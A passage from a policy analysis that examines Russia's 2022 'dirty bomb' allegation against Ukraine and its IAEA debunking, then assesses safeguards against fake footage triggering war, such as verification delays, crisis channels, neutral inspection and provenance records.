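On 24 October 2022 Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build a dirty bomb and that the work was in its "final stage", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). Because Russia's allegations concerned particular places, inspectors could check them by visiting a laboratory in Kyiv, a mining and processing plant, and a machine-building plant in Dnipro. The 2011 forecast of a massacre in Benghazi, by contrast, was impossible to test. On 3 November the IAEA (2022) reported that Ukraine had given its inspectors unfettered access and that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials, though they were still waiting for the results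 of environmental samples. Two weeks later the agency adopted a resolution welcoming the finding, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022).

The debunking lag was therefore 11 days, which is quick for a wartime inspection. But Russia's urgent warnings had stopped six days before the inspectors reported, so the findings can't have stopped them. The invitation to inspectors may have helped earlier. A government secretly building a bomb would have been unlikely to invite them, and Putin could not easily object to inspections once he had called for them himself.

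Western governments that already had their own information could reject the claim within hours, without waiting for the IAEA. On 24 October, a US military official said that the Ukrainians were not building a dirty bomb and that the Pentagon monitored the matter every day (Washington Times, 2022). These governments knew much less about Russia's intentions, and Biden said on 25 October that he did not know whether Russia was planning a staged attack.

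The American response was almost entirely statements and private diplomacy. CSIS considers this wise, because Russian leaders may have sincerely believed the allegation. If they did, American bomber patrols or a nuclear alert would have seemed to confirm that an attack was coming. Washington also encouraged India and China to speak out against nuclear use, and American officials later said that this had helped to deter Putin. Those officials were assessing their own policy, and nobody outside the Kremlin can check the claim. Russia's position also became less desperate. Its forces completed their withdrawal from the city of Kherson on 9 November, so the allegation soon became less useful, whatever its purpose had been.

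Analysts disagree about how close the world came to a wider war. Polina Sinovets, as summarised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), says it came very close to a second Cuban missile crisis. Perkovich also takes the danger that autumn seriously. American intelligence services told Biden that there was up to a 50 per cent chance of Russia using nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. But Perkovich dates the urgent threat to late September and early October, before the allegation. CSIS notes that American officials saw no unusual movements of Russian nuclear forces, and gives five possible explanations for the campaign, ranging from preparation for a nuclear strike to a distraction.

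The episode supports the sceptics in one respect, because a false accusation from the highest level of a nuclear power did not deceive the governments it was meant to alarm. It is a weaker test of synthetic media. Drollette says Sinovets describes deepfakes as part of the campaign, but the public record is mainly telephone calls, letters and speeches, and Western leaders had days to respond. Russia has kept making such accusations. In February 2026 one of its intelligence services accused Britain and France of considering transferring nuclear weapons to Ukraine, which they quickly denied, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026).

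### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Officials could refuse to cite footage until somebody has checked it. This takes little effort and would have prevented some known mistakes, such as Israel's foreign minister posting the Evin video and an Indian minister sharing a picture of a naval drill as an attack on Karachi. But officials can still ignore the results of a check. The case for intervention in Libya in 2011 included the claim of air attacks on protesters despite the Pentagon's public doubts.

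A compulsory delay would be stronger. Dumbacher suggests that future presidents should have to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence staff a set period to validate the information behind it. In the second illustration, extending the time for a check from 6 to 24 hours raises the chance of finishing it from 22 to 63 per cent, without new technology. The United States can wait because enough of its weapons would survive a first attack. A state with a small arsenal may fear losing it, and would be harder to persuade. Delay can also lead to more deaths when a massacre is real, so it makes more sense for bombing than for sanctions or an arms embargo.

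Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic*, also favors institutions over technical fixes as the final safeguard against deepfakes. CISS proposes a unit in Pakistan's cyber command that would detect and rebut fakes in real time. The unit could stop Pakistan's leaders from acting on a fake, but Indians would have little reason to believe its findings, so CISS also recommends that countries in the region agree on common procedures for identifying synthetic media.

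Crisis channels let one government ask another directly whether a video is real. The best evidence for them comes from the Cold War and from the private diplomacy of October 2022. But Shoigu also used telephone calls to spread the dirty bomb allegation, so a channel can carry false claims as well as corrections. Because voices can be cloned, each side also has to confirm who is calling. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel is too new to have a record in a crisis, and it may not cover a dispute over footage of a massacre. The two governments could agree now that a viral fake counts as an incident and name the people who would respond.

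Neutral inspection has the strongest evidence behind it. In Ukraine, inspectors from neither side were able to base their finding on physical access. This worked because the accused government wanted them there. Iraq kept investigators out of occupied Kuwait, and Amnesty could not enter Iran after the Minab strike. Inspection is also too slow for decisions that leaders must make within hours, so it is more useful for preventing a false claim from becoming a lasting justification for war.

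Provenance records are digitally signed logs that a camera or editing program attaches to a file to show when it was made and how it was changed. Nobody has yet tested them in a war at any scale. Ordinary metadata helped greatly in exposing the Donbas videos, but only because their makers had been careless. A signed record would be harder to forge, and might have rebutted the claim that the photograph of the Minab graves was AI-generated. It would not have exposed a staged scene, because a real camera filming actors produces a genuine record. People may also come to treat every unsigned video as fake, which would most harm witnesses who have old phones or must hide their identity from their own government.

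Governments could also limit their own use of deepfakes. Byman and colleagues expect democracies to be tempted to use them, and propose that American officials from many agencies weigh the benefits of each operation against the harm to public trust. They model this on the existing process for deciding whether to exploit a software flaw or report it. Governments could not easily verify that others were limiting their use. But when a government's denial is the fastest way to check a video, other states will be less likely to believe it if they suspect that government of making deepfakes.
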